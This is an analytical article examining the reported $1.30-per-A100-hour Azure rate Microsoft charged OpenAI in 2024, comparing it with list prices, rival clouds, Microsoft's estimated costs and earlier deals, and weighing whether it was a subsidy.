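# The discounted Azure GPU rates that Microsoft charged OpenAI

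## What was reported, and what the $1.30 figure measures

In 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran its AI models on computers it rented through Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. In July of that year the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft charged OpenAI about $1.30 an hour for each Nvidia A100 chip. The public price that year was about $3.40 per chip, based on the $27.197 an hour that The Next Platform (2024) gave for an Azure machine with eight A100s. Neither company has published the contract.

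The A100 is a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. It was Nvidia's main data-centre chip for AI from 2020 until the H100 succeeded it, and a server usually holds eight of them. Their use is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU rented or used for one hour, so a customer who rents 1,000 GPUs for a day buys 24,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI needed GPUs for training, the computing that produces a model, and for inference, the computing that runs the model each time someone types a question into ChatGPT. The cost of inference rises with the size of the audience.

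OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft began in 2019, when Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment and OpenAI agreed to develop its products exclusively on Azure. The Information reported in an earlier article that the deal included a lot of Azure credits, which OpenAI could spend only on Microsoft's cloud. Five years later, OpenAI still owned no significant amount of AI hardware, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Much of the hardware it rented was A100 chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates that there were about 25,000 of them in Microsoft's first major training cluster, in Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. ChatGPT also launched on A100s, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*.

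### The July 2024 report and its sources

Amir Efrati and Aaron Holmes wrote the article, *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year*. Only the opening lines are outside the paywall. In them, Efrati and Holmes present the $5 billion figure as their own analysis, based on "previously undisclosed internal financial data and people involved in the business". The other details come from outlets that quoted or summarised the article, and their accounts sometimes differ.

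The largest cost was inference. According to the report, which Ed Zitron quotes in *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, a sceptical essay on the company's finances, OpenAI was as of March "on track to spend nearly $4 billion" in 2024 on Microsoft servers for ChatGPT and its underlying models. The report credited this to a "person with direct knowledge of the spending". A second passage, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) copied onto his blog, describes the source as someone who knew the server cluster OpenAI rented. That person said the cluster had the equivalent of 350,000 A100 chips, about 290,000 of which were running ChatGPT. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics adds that the hardware was running near full capacity.

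Training, including payments for data, could cost as much as $3 billion. Data Center Dynamics attributes this figure to financial documents that The Information had seen. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* (2024), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes it to a person with knowledge of the costs. Either way, the figure was a forecast made partway through a year in which OpenAI had sped up training beyond its original plan.

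The reporters estimated several of the other numbers themselves. They put the cost of about 1,500 employees at $1.5 billion and called this a guesstimate; according to the DeepLearning.AI article, it drew on an OpenAI source and open job listings. They projected full-year revenue of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion when OpenAI was taking in about $283 million a month. The $5 billion loss comes from subtracting such costs from this projected revenue, so it mixes sourced figures with guesses.

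The outlets that relayed the $1.30 figure state it as fact, without saying whether it came from a contract, an invoice or the person who described the cluster. There may well have been good grounds for the figure, but its public sourcing is weaker than that of the $4 billion and 350,000-chip figures, which are at least attributed to a source the coverage describes.

### Chip or server

Data Center Dynamics wrote that Microsoft charged about $1.30 "per A100 server per hour". The Decoder, a German AI news site, wrote that the price was per chip. With eight chips to a server, the two readings differ by a factor of eight.

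The $1.30 is almost certainly an hourly price per GPU, because the DeepLearning.AI article gives a price of around $10.30 an hour for an eight-GPU server, or $1.29 per GPU. The article compares this with public prices for the same server of $13.64 an hour on a three-year plan and $27.20 with no commitment. The $27.20 figure matches The Next Platform's price for an eight-A100 machine. If $1.30 were the price of the whole server, OpenAI would have paid 16 cents per GPU, less than a twentieth of the list price.

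Data Center Dynamics also reported 350,000 servers, where the passage on Willison's blog has 350,000 chips. That many servers would hold 2.8 million A100s, more than a hundred times as many as the Iowa cluster. Data Center Dynamics appears to have substituted servers for chips in both the count and the price, and the price is per chip.

### Where the $4 billion probably came from

A year has 8,760 hours. If OpenAI rented the whole cluster around the clock, the bill was:

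350,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $1.30 = $3.99 billion

The unrounded server price of $10.30 gives $3.95 billion. Both fit "nearly $4 billion". Had Microsoft charged $1.30 for each eight-chip server, the same cluster would have cost about $0.5 billion. (The sum cannot catch the double slip at Data Center Dynamics, since 350,000 servers at $1.30 each also come to $3.99 billion. Only the wording of the original passage and the $10.30 price rule that version out.)

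Efrati and Holmes probably got the $4 billion total by multiplying a chip count by a price, though this is an inference. In the passage on Willison's blog, they call the figure "our estimate" and say it came from a person who knew the cluster. If they did calculate it that way, the total would match the rate automatically, and the match would not be further evidence for the rate.

Someone with "direct knowledge of the spending", the phrase Zitron quotes, could have supplied the $4 billion separately, in which case the chip count, the price and the total would support one another. Or the reporters might have started from the total and divided, which also gives about $1.30. An odd figure like $10.30 looks more like a price copied from a document than the result of a division, but that is a guess. Nothing public shows which of the three numbers came first.

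### What "equivalent" does to the price

The source counted the equivalent of 350,000 A100s, meaning the number of A100s that would do the same work as the actual fleet. The wording suggests that some of the chips were not A100s. SemiAnalysis describes Microsoft building training clusters for OpenAI with H100s from 2023 and with their successor, the H200, in 2024, but how many newer chips served ChatGPT is unknown.

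The conversion matters because newer chips cost more per hour but less per unit of work. According to Latent Space, Nvidia pitched the H100 as offering three times the power at twice the price. If each H100 counts as three A100s, a hypothetical fleet of 200,000 A100s and 50,000 H100s equals 350,000 A100-equivalents. If $1.30 was the average hourly price of an A100-equivalent, then OpenAI paid $3.90 an hour for each H100 and the yearly bill was $3.99 billion, as before. If $1.30 was the price of an actual A100 and an H100 cost twice that, $2.60, the bill falls to $3.42 billion and the average per equivalent to $1.11.

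The secondary reports suggest that the figure is a price for real A100s, since they quote it per A100 or per eight-GPU server and compare it with the list price of that machine. If so, multiplying it by a count of A100 equivalents would overstate the bill somewhat. The size of the error depends on the mix of chips and on the conversion factor, which varies by job because a newer chip's advantage is larger on jobs limited by arithmetic speed than on those limited by memory speed. Inference is often limited by memory speed.

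### The report against later documents

In November 2025, Ed Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* published figures from documents that he said showed OpenAI's quarterly inference spending on Azure. He had discussed the figures with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, and Microsoft and OpenAI both declined to comment to the reporter. The total for 2024 was $3.767 billion, within 6% of the calculated $3.99 billion, which on its face strongly supports the July report.

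The quarterly figures fit less well. From January to March, 350,000 A100s at $1.30 an hour would have cost about $994 million, but the documents list $546.8 million. They give no chip counts, so we can't calculate a rate from them alone. We can calculate how many A100s each bill would have paid for if the $1.30 rate is right.

| Quarter of 2024 | Azure inference bill, from Zitron's documents | A100s that the bill would rent at $1.30 (calculated) |
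|---|---|---|
| January–March | $546.8 million | 193,000 |
| April–June | $748.3 million | 264,000 |
| July–September | $1,005 million | 350,000 |
| October–December | $1,467 million | 511,000 |

Growth during the year is the simplest explanation. The bill nearly tripled between the first quarter and the last, and it reached the level of a 350,000-chip cluster in the third quarter, when The Information published. The source described the cluster in the present tense, so the description may date from the summer. The "nearly $4 billion" as of March would then have to be a forecast that allowed for growth, because that spring's bills were running at little more than half that pace.

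If OpenAI already had 350,000 chips in March at $1.30 an hour each, they would have cost $994 million in the second quarter, but the bill for that quarter was $748.3 million. Growth after March can't explain the gap, because more chips would have raised the bill. If the cluster was already that large at the start of the year, the first-quarter bill implies a price of about 72 cents an hour, a much deeper discount than reported. The documents are compatible with either a smaller early cluster at $1.30 or a cluster of 350,000 chips at a lower price. The third-quarter bill fits 350,000 chips at $1.30, but this doesn't confirm the price, because the calculation assumes it.

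OpenAI's own figures are lower. According to Epoch AI, documents that the company shared with investors in September 2024 put the year's inference costs at $1.8 billion, enough to rent about 158,000 A100s all year at $1.30 an hour. Epoch AI warns against relying on the documents completely, since they include projections for the last quarter, but finds the number plausible because it leaves a margin of about 50% on revenue of about $3.7 billion. In October 2024, The Information reported inference costs of $2 billion, half its July figure. In June 2026, Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published audited accounts that the Financial Times had independently verified. They show a "cost of revenue" of $2.65 billion for 2024, which is $1.1 billion less than the Azure total. That category should include the cost of serving customers, and TechSpot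 attributes its growth in 2025 mostly to inference.

Different cost categories could account for much of this. ChatGPT had far more free users than paying ones, and OpenAI may book the computing for free users outside its inference costs, as Epoch AI notes in a later study of whether AI companies can become profitable. OpenAI might count that computing as marketing, but its entire sales and marketing expense in 2024 was $1.11 billion. Adding all of that to the cost of revenue gives $3.76 billion, which barely reaches the Azure total and leaves nothing for salespeople or advertising. If both sets of figures are right, OpenAI must have counted some of the inference spending in the documents as research and development.

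The accounts for 2025 support the same reading. The first set of documents puts OpenAI's inference on Azure at $8.67 billion for the first nine months. In the audited accounts, OpenAI's full-year payments to Microsoft outside research and development total about $6.6 billion. For both figures to be right, at least $2 billion of what Microsoft billed as inference would have to be recorded as research in OpenAI's books. That is possible, because a laboratory that runs a model to test it or to generate training data is doing inference for research. No published document confirms that OpenAI sorted its costs this way.

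There is also some reason for caution about the first set of documents. They include OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under their revenue share, reported as 20%, and the 2024 payments imply revenue of at least $2.47 billion, while the audited figure is $3.7 billion. Zitron wrote that he could not reconcile the documents with earlier reports, and the gap suggests that the documents omit something or define their terms in a way that nobody has explained.

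Credits are a weaker explanation for the shortfall. If the Azure figures were net of credits, OpenAI might have used a larger cluster at the full $1.30 than the low bill for early 2024 suggests. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cites a source of the news site TechCrunch who said that credits covered much of OpenAI's training, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. Late payment does not explain the shortfall, since Zitron specifies that the figures follow accrual accounting, which assigns each cost to the quarter it arose.

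## How large the discount was: list price, market price and Microsoft's cost

OpenAI's $1.30 an hour was 62% to 68% below Azure's list price, the public pay-as-you-go rate. It was only 4% to 28% below what Azure charges anyone who reserves the same machine for three years, and at least one smaller cloud company rented out A100s for a cent less with no commitment. Microsoft has not published its own cost per chip. Estimates from hardware prices put it close to $1.30, so Microsoft may have made a small profit or a small loss on the computing.

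### Azure's list and commitment prices

Azure rents out A100s in machines of eight, with either 40 or 80 GB of memory per GPU. In September 2023 the list price was $3.40 per GPU-hour for the 40 GB version and $4.10 for the 80 GB version, according to codekansas's *Miscellaneous Azure Notes* (2023), a developer's blog post. The prices in 2026 were the same. Holori, a cloud-price site, lists the 40 GB machine at $27.197 an hour (*Azure standard nd96asr Price*, 2026) and the 80 GB machine at $32.77 (*Azure standard nd96amsr Price*, 2026). *BOA Constrictor* (2026), a paper on renting GPUs within a budget, also uses $3.40, from Azure's May 2026 price list. The Next Platform's 2024 figure matches, so the list price almost certainly stayed the same throughout.

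Commitment prices are lower public prices for customers who promise to keep paying for one or three years. Microsoft's *Azure Purchasing Models* describes two kinds. A reservation ties the customer to one type of machine and takes up to 72% off the list price. A savings plan takes up to 65% off for customers who promise to spend a fixed sum per hour, which they can spread over different machines.

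| Azure price per A100-hour | 40 GB | 80 GB | Discount at $1.30 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $3.40 | $4.10 | 62% to 68% |
| One-year reservation | $2.35 | $2.62 | 45% to 50% |
| Three-year savings plan | $1.70 | $2.13 | 24% to 39% |
| Three-year reservation | $1.36 | $1.80 | 4% to 28% |

The commitment prices in the table are Holori's from 2026, and some may have been different in 2024. The three-year savings plan price hardly changed. It was $13.63 for a server in 2026, within a cent of the three-year price in the DeepLearning.AI article. The cheaper three-year reservation, at $10.88, was probably also available in 2024. OpenAI saved about 5% compared with that price, while the article's figures imply a saving of 24%.

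Neither the memory size of the chips OpenAI rented nor the length of its commitment is public. The commitment matters more. If OpenAI committed to keeping its chips for three years, it paid roughly what any customer would have paid on the same terms. If it could add and drop chips freely, it got the three-year price without the risk of paying for chips it no longer needed, which is valuable to a company with such unpredictable demand.

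Any large customer would expect to pay less than the list price. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found from a few custom quotes that cloud companies' prices were negotiable and could be substantially lower than their public ones.

### What other clouds charged for an A100

Cloud companies that specialise in GPUs often charged far less than Azure. Lambda's *The fastest access to enterprise-grade cloud GPUs*, a price page from April 2024, lists a server with eight 40 GB A100s at $10.32 an hour, or $1.29 per chip, and one with eight 80 GB chips at $14.32, or $1.79 per chip, both without a commitment. The first price is within two cents of the hourly server price that OpenAI reportedly paid. The match is probably a coincidence, but it means OpenAI's rate was ordinary for this market.

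CoreWeave, another specialised cloud, charged more. In September 2024 its price for an A100 was $2.06 to $2.21 an hour, plus a cent for each processor core and half a cent for each gigabyte of ordinary memory. Enough cores and memory to match Azure's 40 GB machine, which has 96 cores and 838 gigabytes for its eight GPUs, added about 64 cents per GPU, for a total of $2.70 to $2.85. OpenAI's rate was a little over 50% below that. But CoreWeave also offered discounts of up to 60% to customers who reserved machines around the clock, and the full discount would have lowered its price to about $1.10.

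The price gap between large and specialised clouds existed before 2024. *MosaicBERT* (2023), a paper on training a language model cheaply, listed mid-2023 prices for a 40 GB A100 of $4.10 at Amazon, $2.46 at Google and $1.10 at Lambda. The gap is unlikely to come from the cost of running the hardware. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, a SemiAnalysis article, argue that the large clouds run their data centres more efficiently than the specialists do. The specialists save on software, since a customer who only wants GPUs has little use for the databases and other services that a general-purpose cloud has to maintain. OpenAI was such a customer for much of what it rented, so Azure's list price is a poor guide to the market value of that computing.

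The price of one server also doesn't guarantee that anyone could rent 350,000 chips at that rate. The largest reservation on Lambda's price page was for 32,000 GPUs. Few companies besides Microsoft could have supplied a cluster of OpenAI's size, which might have justified a higher price.

By 2024, however, the A100 was an ageing chip. Lambda offered H100s for $1.89 an hour to customers who reserved at least 64 of them for three years. If an H100 does the work of three A100s, as Nvidia claimed, that price is equivalent to 63 cents an hour for an A100. If it does the work of only two, the equivalent is 95 cents. In both cases, $1.30 an hour for an A100 was more than Lambda's price for the same work on H100s.

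### What an A100-hour cost Microsoft

Microsoft doesn't disclose what it pays for servers, but Cottier and colleagues collected enough prices for a rough estimate. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. A complete server from Nvidia cost 1.66 times as much as its eight GPUs alone, since it also contains ordinary processors, memory and the links between the chips, and Nvidia adds a markup. The network that joins servers into a cluster accounts for about 19% of the cluster's total cost, which means multiplying the server's cost by another 1.23. The hardware cost of one installed A100 is then:

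$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 = about $30,600

That is $0.87 an hour when spread over every hour of four years, or $0.58 over six years. Both figures are well below $1.30, but they leave out energy, buildings, staff and the cost of the money tied up in the hardware.

Two other estimates fill most of the gap. Epoch AI, in its model of a data centre owned by a large US cloud company, puts the yearly cost of servers and networking at 24% of their purchase price. This covers the ageing of the equipment and the return that investors expect. For a $30,600 A100, it is about $7,350 a year, or 84 cents an hour. Patel and Nishball put hosting at $1,871 a month for a server with eight H100s, or 32 cents per GPU-hour. The total is $1.16, which would leave Microsoft 14 cents an hour, or 11% of the price. The hosting figure is probably too high for Microsoft, because an A100 draws less power than an H100 and Microsoft's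 data centres waste less power than the rented facilities Patel and Nishball considered.

The total depends on the chip price. The A100's price had fallen to $12,500 by 2022, which would lower the total to $1.02 an hour. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of what academic researchers can train on their budgets, cites a server retailer's price of $19,000 in September 2024. That would raise the total to $1.38, and Microsoft would have lost money, but a company that buys A100s by the tens of thousands almost certainly pays less than a retailer's price. Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates of hardware costs accurate only to within a factor of two. Halving the hardware cost would put the total at $0.74 an hour, and doubling it would put the total at $2.00.

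The lifespan of the equipment matters nearly as much. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre rises from about $7 billion to about $13 billion if the servers last three years instead of seven. Idle time would also reduce the margin. At a cost of $1.16 for every hour, used or not, Microsoft would break even only if OpenAI paid for at least 89% of the hours. If OpenAI rented its cluster around the clock, as the $4 billion calculation assumes, OpenAI carried the risk of idle time.

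The rate could therefore have covered Microsoft's costs, probably without much to spare, but this arithmetic cannot establish the margin. Direct evidence is scarce. According to Quartz, jurors in the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman heard Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, put the company's total revenue from the OpenAI relationship at roughly $9.5 billion. The margin cannot be calculated from that figure without the matching costs. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, describes a 2019 email in which Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from Azure revenue. Hood evidently expected the computing to be profitable eventually, but the email predates the reported rate by five years.

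### The documented discount of 2016

The only case where documents record both the discount and its cost to Microsoft comes from the same lawsuit, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI did its early research on Amazon's cloud. According to an internal Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, described by GeekWire, Amazon sold OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million, a discount of 80%. These figures are second-hand, but Microsoft had reason to get them right because the Amazon contract was up for renewal that September and Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer.

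Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of Azure services for $10 million. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, described the deal to Musk as a $50 million donation of computing over three years. Microsoft at first also wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure, according to GeekWire. Musk wrote that the proposal made him feel nauseous, and Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the condition.

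Emails between Microsoft executives show that OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU-hour against a list price of $1.15, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. That is a 79% discount, while the totals imply 83%. At $0.24 an hour, $10 million buys about 42 million GPU-hours, worth $48 million at list price. The other $12 million of the list-price total may have been storage and other services, but this isn't clear from the emails.

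Microsoft executive Brett Tanzer wrote that the company had projected a loss of $15 million over three years, and that OpenAI would use up the whole allowance in half that time. Microsoft must have expected to spend about $25 million to lose $15 million on a $10 million payment. That is 42% of the services' $60 million list price. At the same ratio, a GPU-hour listed at $1.15 cost Microsoft about 48 cents, twice what OpenAI paid for it.

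If the ratio still held in 2024, an A100-hour would have cost Microsoft $1.42 to $1.71, and the $1.30 rate would have been below cost. But it is doubtful that the ratio held, because it comes from older chips and a much smaller GPU business. Azure has also since offered 40 GB A100s to any three-year customer at 40% of the list price, and Microsoft would be unlikely to make that standing offer if each sale lost money.

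Microsoft wanted publicity in return. The slide deck mentioned "thought leadership" in AI and a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU machines. Quartz reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that the company had expected promotional benefits from giving OpenAI the early discounts.

### The request that Microsoft refused

In August 2017, after an OpenAI system beat a professional player at the video game Dota 2, Altman asked Nadella for a far larger deal. The next step was a match between teams of five, which would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices. Altman wrote that OpenAI could pay for some of it, "but not that much". The emails became public as trial evidence in May 2026. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) also gives the $300 million figure.

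Jason Zander, a cloud executive, was willing to go ahead if the deal broke even, or if the loss was "reasonable to think of as a marketing expense". A few days later he had figures showing that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million over the current contract, which made it "a non-starter". Microsoft declined, and according to GeekWire OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. Altman then made a smaller request, for $35 million to $50 million in additional credits, and proposed a partnership with Xbox, PC Gamer reports, but the Xbox team would not cover the cost.

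In January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that the company had not earned much branding or marketing benefit from the first deal, and that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". The best remaining argument for another discount was the risk of losing OpenAI. Scott worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and disparage Azure on the way out, and Zander worried that it would then produce a breakthrough that benefited a competitor.

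The 2024 discount looks different in kind from the 2016 one. In 2016 OpenAI paid about a fifth of the list price and roughly half of Microsoft's expected cost, and Microsoft accepted a limited loss in exchange for attention. In 2024 OpenAI paid about a third of the list price or slightly more, which was close to the estimated cost and to Azure's public three-year price. A cloud company can offer a large, steady customer such a price and still earn a margin, because that customer keeps the machines busy. Microsoft expected to lose $1.50 for every dollar that OpenAI paid in the first deal. At the later scale, the same ratio would have meant a $6 billion loss on a $4 billion bill in a single year.

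## How the discount fitted with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of computing, so some of the money OpenAI spent on Azure had come from Microsoft. Microsoft invested partly in cash and partly in Azure credits. The companies also shared revenue, and Microsoft held a stake that would gain value if OpenAI did well. The discounted hourly rate OpenAI paid for GPUs affected its bill, the amount of computing its credits bought, and the size of its reported loss.

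OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure, according to Zitron. As The Decoder points out, the documents Zitron published list only the net payment to Microsoft, which was about $490 million in 2024. This may explain why the payments imply less revenue than OpenAI's audited accounts show. Twenty percent of the audited revenue of $3.7 billion is $740 million, so the figures agree if Microsoft paid back about $250 million.

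### Three rounds of investment

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 came with an option for a second billion. Microsoft also got exclusivity for Azure, a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, and a veto over major decisions, such as a merger or a change in the company's structure. These decisions needed the approval of partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire describes. The companies closed a second deal, for up to $2 billion, in March 2021 and kept it private until January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

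The three rounds add up to $13 billion. Microsoft's annual report for the fiscal year to June 2026 gives the same total and records that the company had paid $11.9 billion of it (Microsoft, 2026). More than three years after the last round, Microsoft still owed $1.1 billion. The delay could mean that OpenAI drew on the commitment as it used computing, or equally that Microsoft was paying cash in instalments.

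Neither company has published how much of Microsoft's investment was credits, so the evidence comes from news reports. The Information saw internal data showing that OpenAI had "barely generated revenue" as an Azure customer after the 2019 deal, because the credits let it train its models "practically for free". OpenAI's own revenue was only tens of millions of dollars at the time. TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025) cites a source who said that credits later still paid for most of OpenAI's training but little of its inference.

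TechCrunch cites earlier reports that OpenAI spent about $5.6 billion on computing in 2024. According to Zitron's documents, inference on Azure cost $3.77 billion that year, which leaves about $1.8 billion for training and other research. If both figures are right, credits probably covered most of the remainder. But the figures come from different sources, which may define computing differently.

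The training was "practically for free" only in the sense that OpenAI spent little cash on it. In exchange for the credits, OpenAI gave Microsoft a claim on its future profits, and that claim later became very valuable.

### What $1 billion of credits bought

An investment in credits is worth as much as the computing it buys, so its value depends on the hourly rate. The table compares $1 billion of credits at the rate OpenAI reportedly paid and at Azure's list price for a 40 GB A100. The last column uses the estimate of $1.16 an hour for Microsoft's own cost.

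| Price per A100-hour | A100-hours for $1 billion | Time it would run 350,000 A100s | Cost to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | 769 million | 3 months | $890 million |
| $3.40 | 294 million | 5 weeks | $340 million |

At list price, Microsoft could have invested $1 billion in credits by spending about $340 million. At $1.30, it would have spent $890 million, almost as much as if it had invested cash. The lower rate therefore made the credits a much larger contribution, although they would appear as $1 billion in an announcement at either rate.

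This comparison is illustrative because the $1.30 rate comes from a report about 2024. The A100 did not exist when Microsoft made its first investment, and the price at which OpenAI redeemed the early credits is unknown. OpenAI may also have paid different rates with credits and with cash.

### A price between an investor and a company it part-owns

Because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, a discount costs it less than it would cost an unrelated seller, though it still loses money on the discount. If Microsoft charges OpenAI a dollar less, Azure's revenue falls by a dollar and OpenAI's loss shrinks by a dollar. With the 27% stake Microsoft held after October 2025, about 27 cents of that improvement belongs to Microsoft, and the other 73 cents go to OpenAI's other owners.

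The real accounting is more complicated. Before the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft had a claim on capped profits, and its share of them didn't have to match a 27% shareholding. Microsoft also calculates its income or loss from OpenAI by a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. Each period it works out how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at their value in the accounts, and records the change since the previous period.

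Microsoft counts what it charges OpenAI as cloud revenue, but records gains and losses on its stake in OpenAI under "other income (expense)", which is outside operating profit. The stake produced net losses of $1.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025. A higher GPU rate would have raised Azure's revenue and increased those losses.

Charging list price could also have damaged the investment. At that price, 350,000 A100s running all year would have cost $10.4 billion instead of $4.0 billion. The extra $6.4 billion is more than The Information expected OpenAI to take in during 2024, and it would have more than doubled the projected $5 billion loss. Investors would presumably have paid less for shares in OpenAI, or Microsoft would have had to put in more money.

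The discount may also have been part of what OpenAI got for its exclusivity, though no published document connects the two. A customer that promises to buy from one supplier can't threaten to leave, so it has good reason to insist on a low price before it signs. Microsoft was the stronger party in at least some of the negotiations. In February 2021, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was willing to "move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money", according to GeekWire.

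Microsoft got some of the discount back through the revenue share. The net payment of $490 million in 2024 was 9% of the reported $5.6 billion computing bill, and the full $740 million was 13%. Increasing the hourly rate of $1.30 by these percentages gives $1.41 to $1.47, which is more than Azure's three-year reservation price of $1.36. This range probably overstates what OpenAI paid for GPUs, because the revenue share was also a return on Microsoft's investment.

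### Whether the discount was a subsidy

Ed Zitron and other critics see the discount as a subsidy that hid OpenAI's true costs. They argue that OpenAI would have lost far more money at the rates other customers pay, and that its business depended on Microsoft keeping the price low.

A related criticism concerns Microsoft's accounts. Om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), a blog post by the technology writer Om Malik, describes cash that leaves Microsoft as an investment and returns as cloud revenue. This reminds Malik of Lucent, a telecom equipment maker that lent customers money to buy its products in the late 1990s. Lucent's earnings looked excellent until the customers went bankrupt and it had to write off billions. Malik accepts that the cases differ, since Microsoft holds shares in OpenAI, whereas Lucent held loans. The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent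 On OpenAI Than The Converse* says it is commonly believed that a substantial part of the $13 billion came back as Azure fees, and adds that only the two companies know when.

Money did flow in a circle between Microsoft and OpenAI, but the discount is hard to reconcile with a plan to inflate Azure's sales. At list price, the same chips would have brought in 2.6 times as much revenue for as long as OpenAI could pay. The early credits don't fit such a plan either, if OpenAI barely showed up as a source of revenue in Microsoft's internal data.

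The size of the supposed subsidy depends almost entirely on what the discounted rate is compared with. The figures below are for OpenAI renting 350,000 A100s around the clock for a year at $1.30 per GPU-hour.

| Yardstick | Price per A100-hour | Difference over a year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Azure list price | $3.40 | OpenAI saves $6.4 billion |
| Azure three-year savings plan | $1.70 | OpenAI saves $1.2 billion |
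| Azure three-year reservation | $1.36 | OpenAI saves $0.2 billion |
| Lambda, no commitment | $1.29 | OpenAI pays $0.03 billion more |
| Microsoft's estimated cost | $1.16 | Microsoft earns $0.4 billion |

List price is the wrong comparison for a customer that rented tens of thousands of machines, because even a customer reserving one could get the three-year price. Comparing OpenAI's rate with Microsoft's cost is the most direct test of a subsidy, but the cost estimate is uncertain. If the cost was $2.00 an hour, the upper estimate, Microsoft would have lost about $2.1 billion over the year.

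A stronger argument for the critics is that GPUs were scarce. If another customer would have paid $2 for an hour that Microsoft sold to OpenAI for $1.30, Microsoft gave up 70 cents, even if $1.30 covered its costs. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, reported evidence that at least one employee of a cloud company worried about this. Their study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, another AI developer. The three partnerships included more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC's announcement.

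FTC staff quote an employee of a cloud provider who wrote that a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs was going to "a few large customers who are getting steep discounts". The employee thought this encouraged hoarding. *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, includes the quotation but does not identify the provider, so the discounts may have been Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's.

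Tech Monitor reports that AI developers received discounted computing, among other resources, through these partnerships. In exchange, they had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. All three partnerships included spending commitments worth billions of dollars, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, warned that such deals could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

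The findings support both sides of the dispute. An employee of one cloud company saw the discounts as steep, and start-ups without a rich investor had to compete for the remaining GPUs. But a customer that commits to spending billions would expect a discount from any supplier. We also don't know how much Microsoft gave up by renting to OpenAI, since that depends on how many other customers wanted its A100s. By 2024 many of those customers could rent H100s, which did the same work for less.

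In a 2019 email, Amy Hood discussed the cap that OpenAI placed on its investors' profits. The cap was so high that Hood doubted it was "terribly constraining", yet Hood expected Azure's revenue from a successful OpenAI to far exceed the capped return. People who see the discount as an ordinary business decision can cite this email, but it is weak evidence about the price in 2024 because Microsoft could have planned to charge little at first and more once OpenAI was established.

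The rate looks more like an ordinary price for a very large customer than a subsidy. Most of Microsoft's support for OpenAI probably took other forms. Microsoft accepted credits from a company with little revenue, and it built data centres before OpenAI could pay for them. Microsoft's Michael Wetter testified in 2026 that many of the costs came before any revenue, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership* (2026). Replacing $1.30 with the list price in an estimate of OpenAI's costs would leave out this support and exaggerate the discount.

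### The new terms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, according to Microsoft's announcement. The revenue share would continue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, though OpenAI could spread the payments over a longer period.

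By then OpenAI had signed large contracts with several of Microsoft's rivals. The Information reported that OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft could provide. For the previous three years, Microsoft had received nearly all of OpenAI's spending on servers.

The companies loosened the arrangement further in 2026. OpenAI can now sell access to its models through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to the technology is no longer exclusive and expires in 2032, according to Om.co. OpenAI will pay the 20% revenue share through 2030, up to a fixed total. Future prices may be closer to what unrelated companies would agree on, because OpenAI can take new work elsewhere. But it has still committed to spend heavily on Azure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of contracted revenue, The Next Platform reports.

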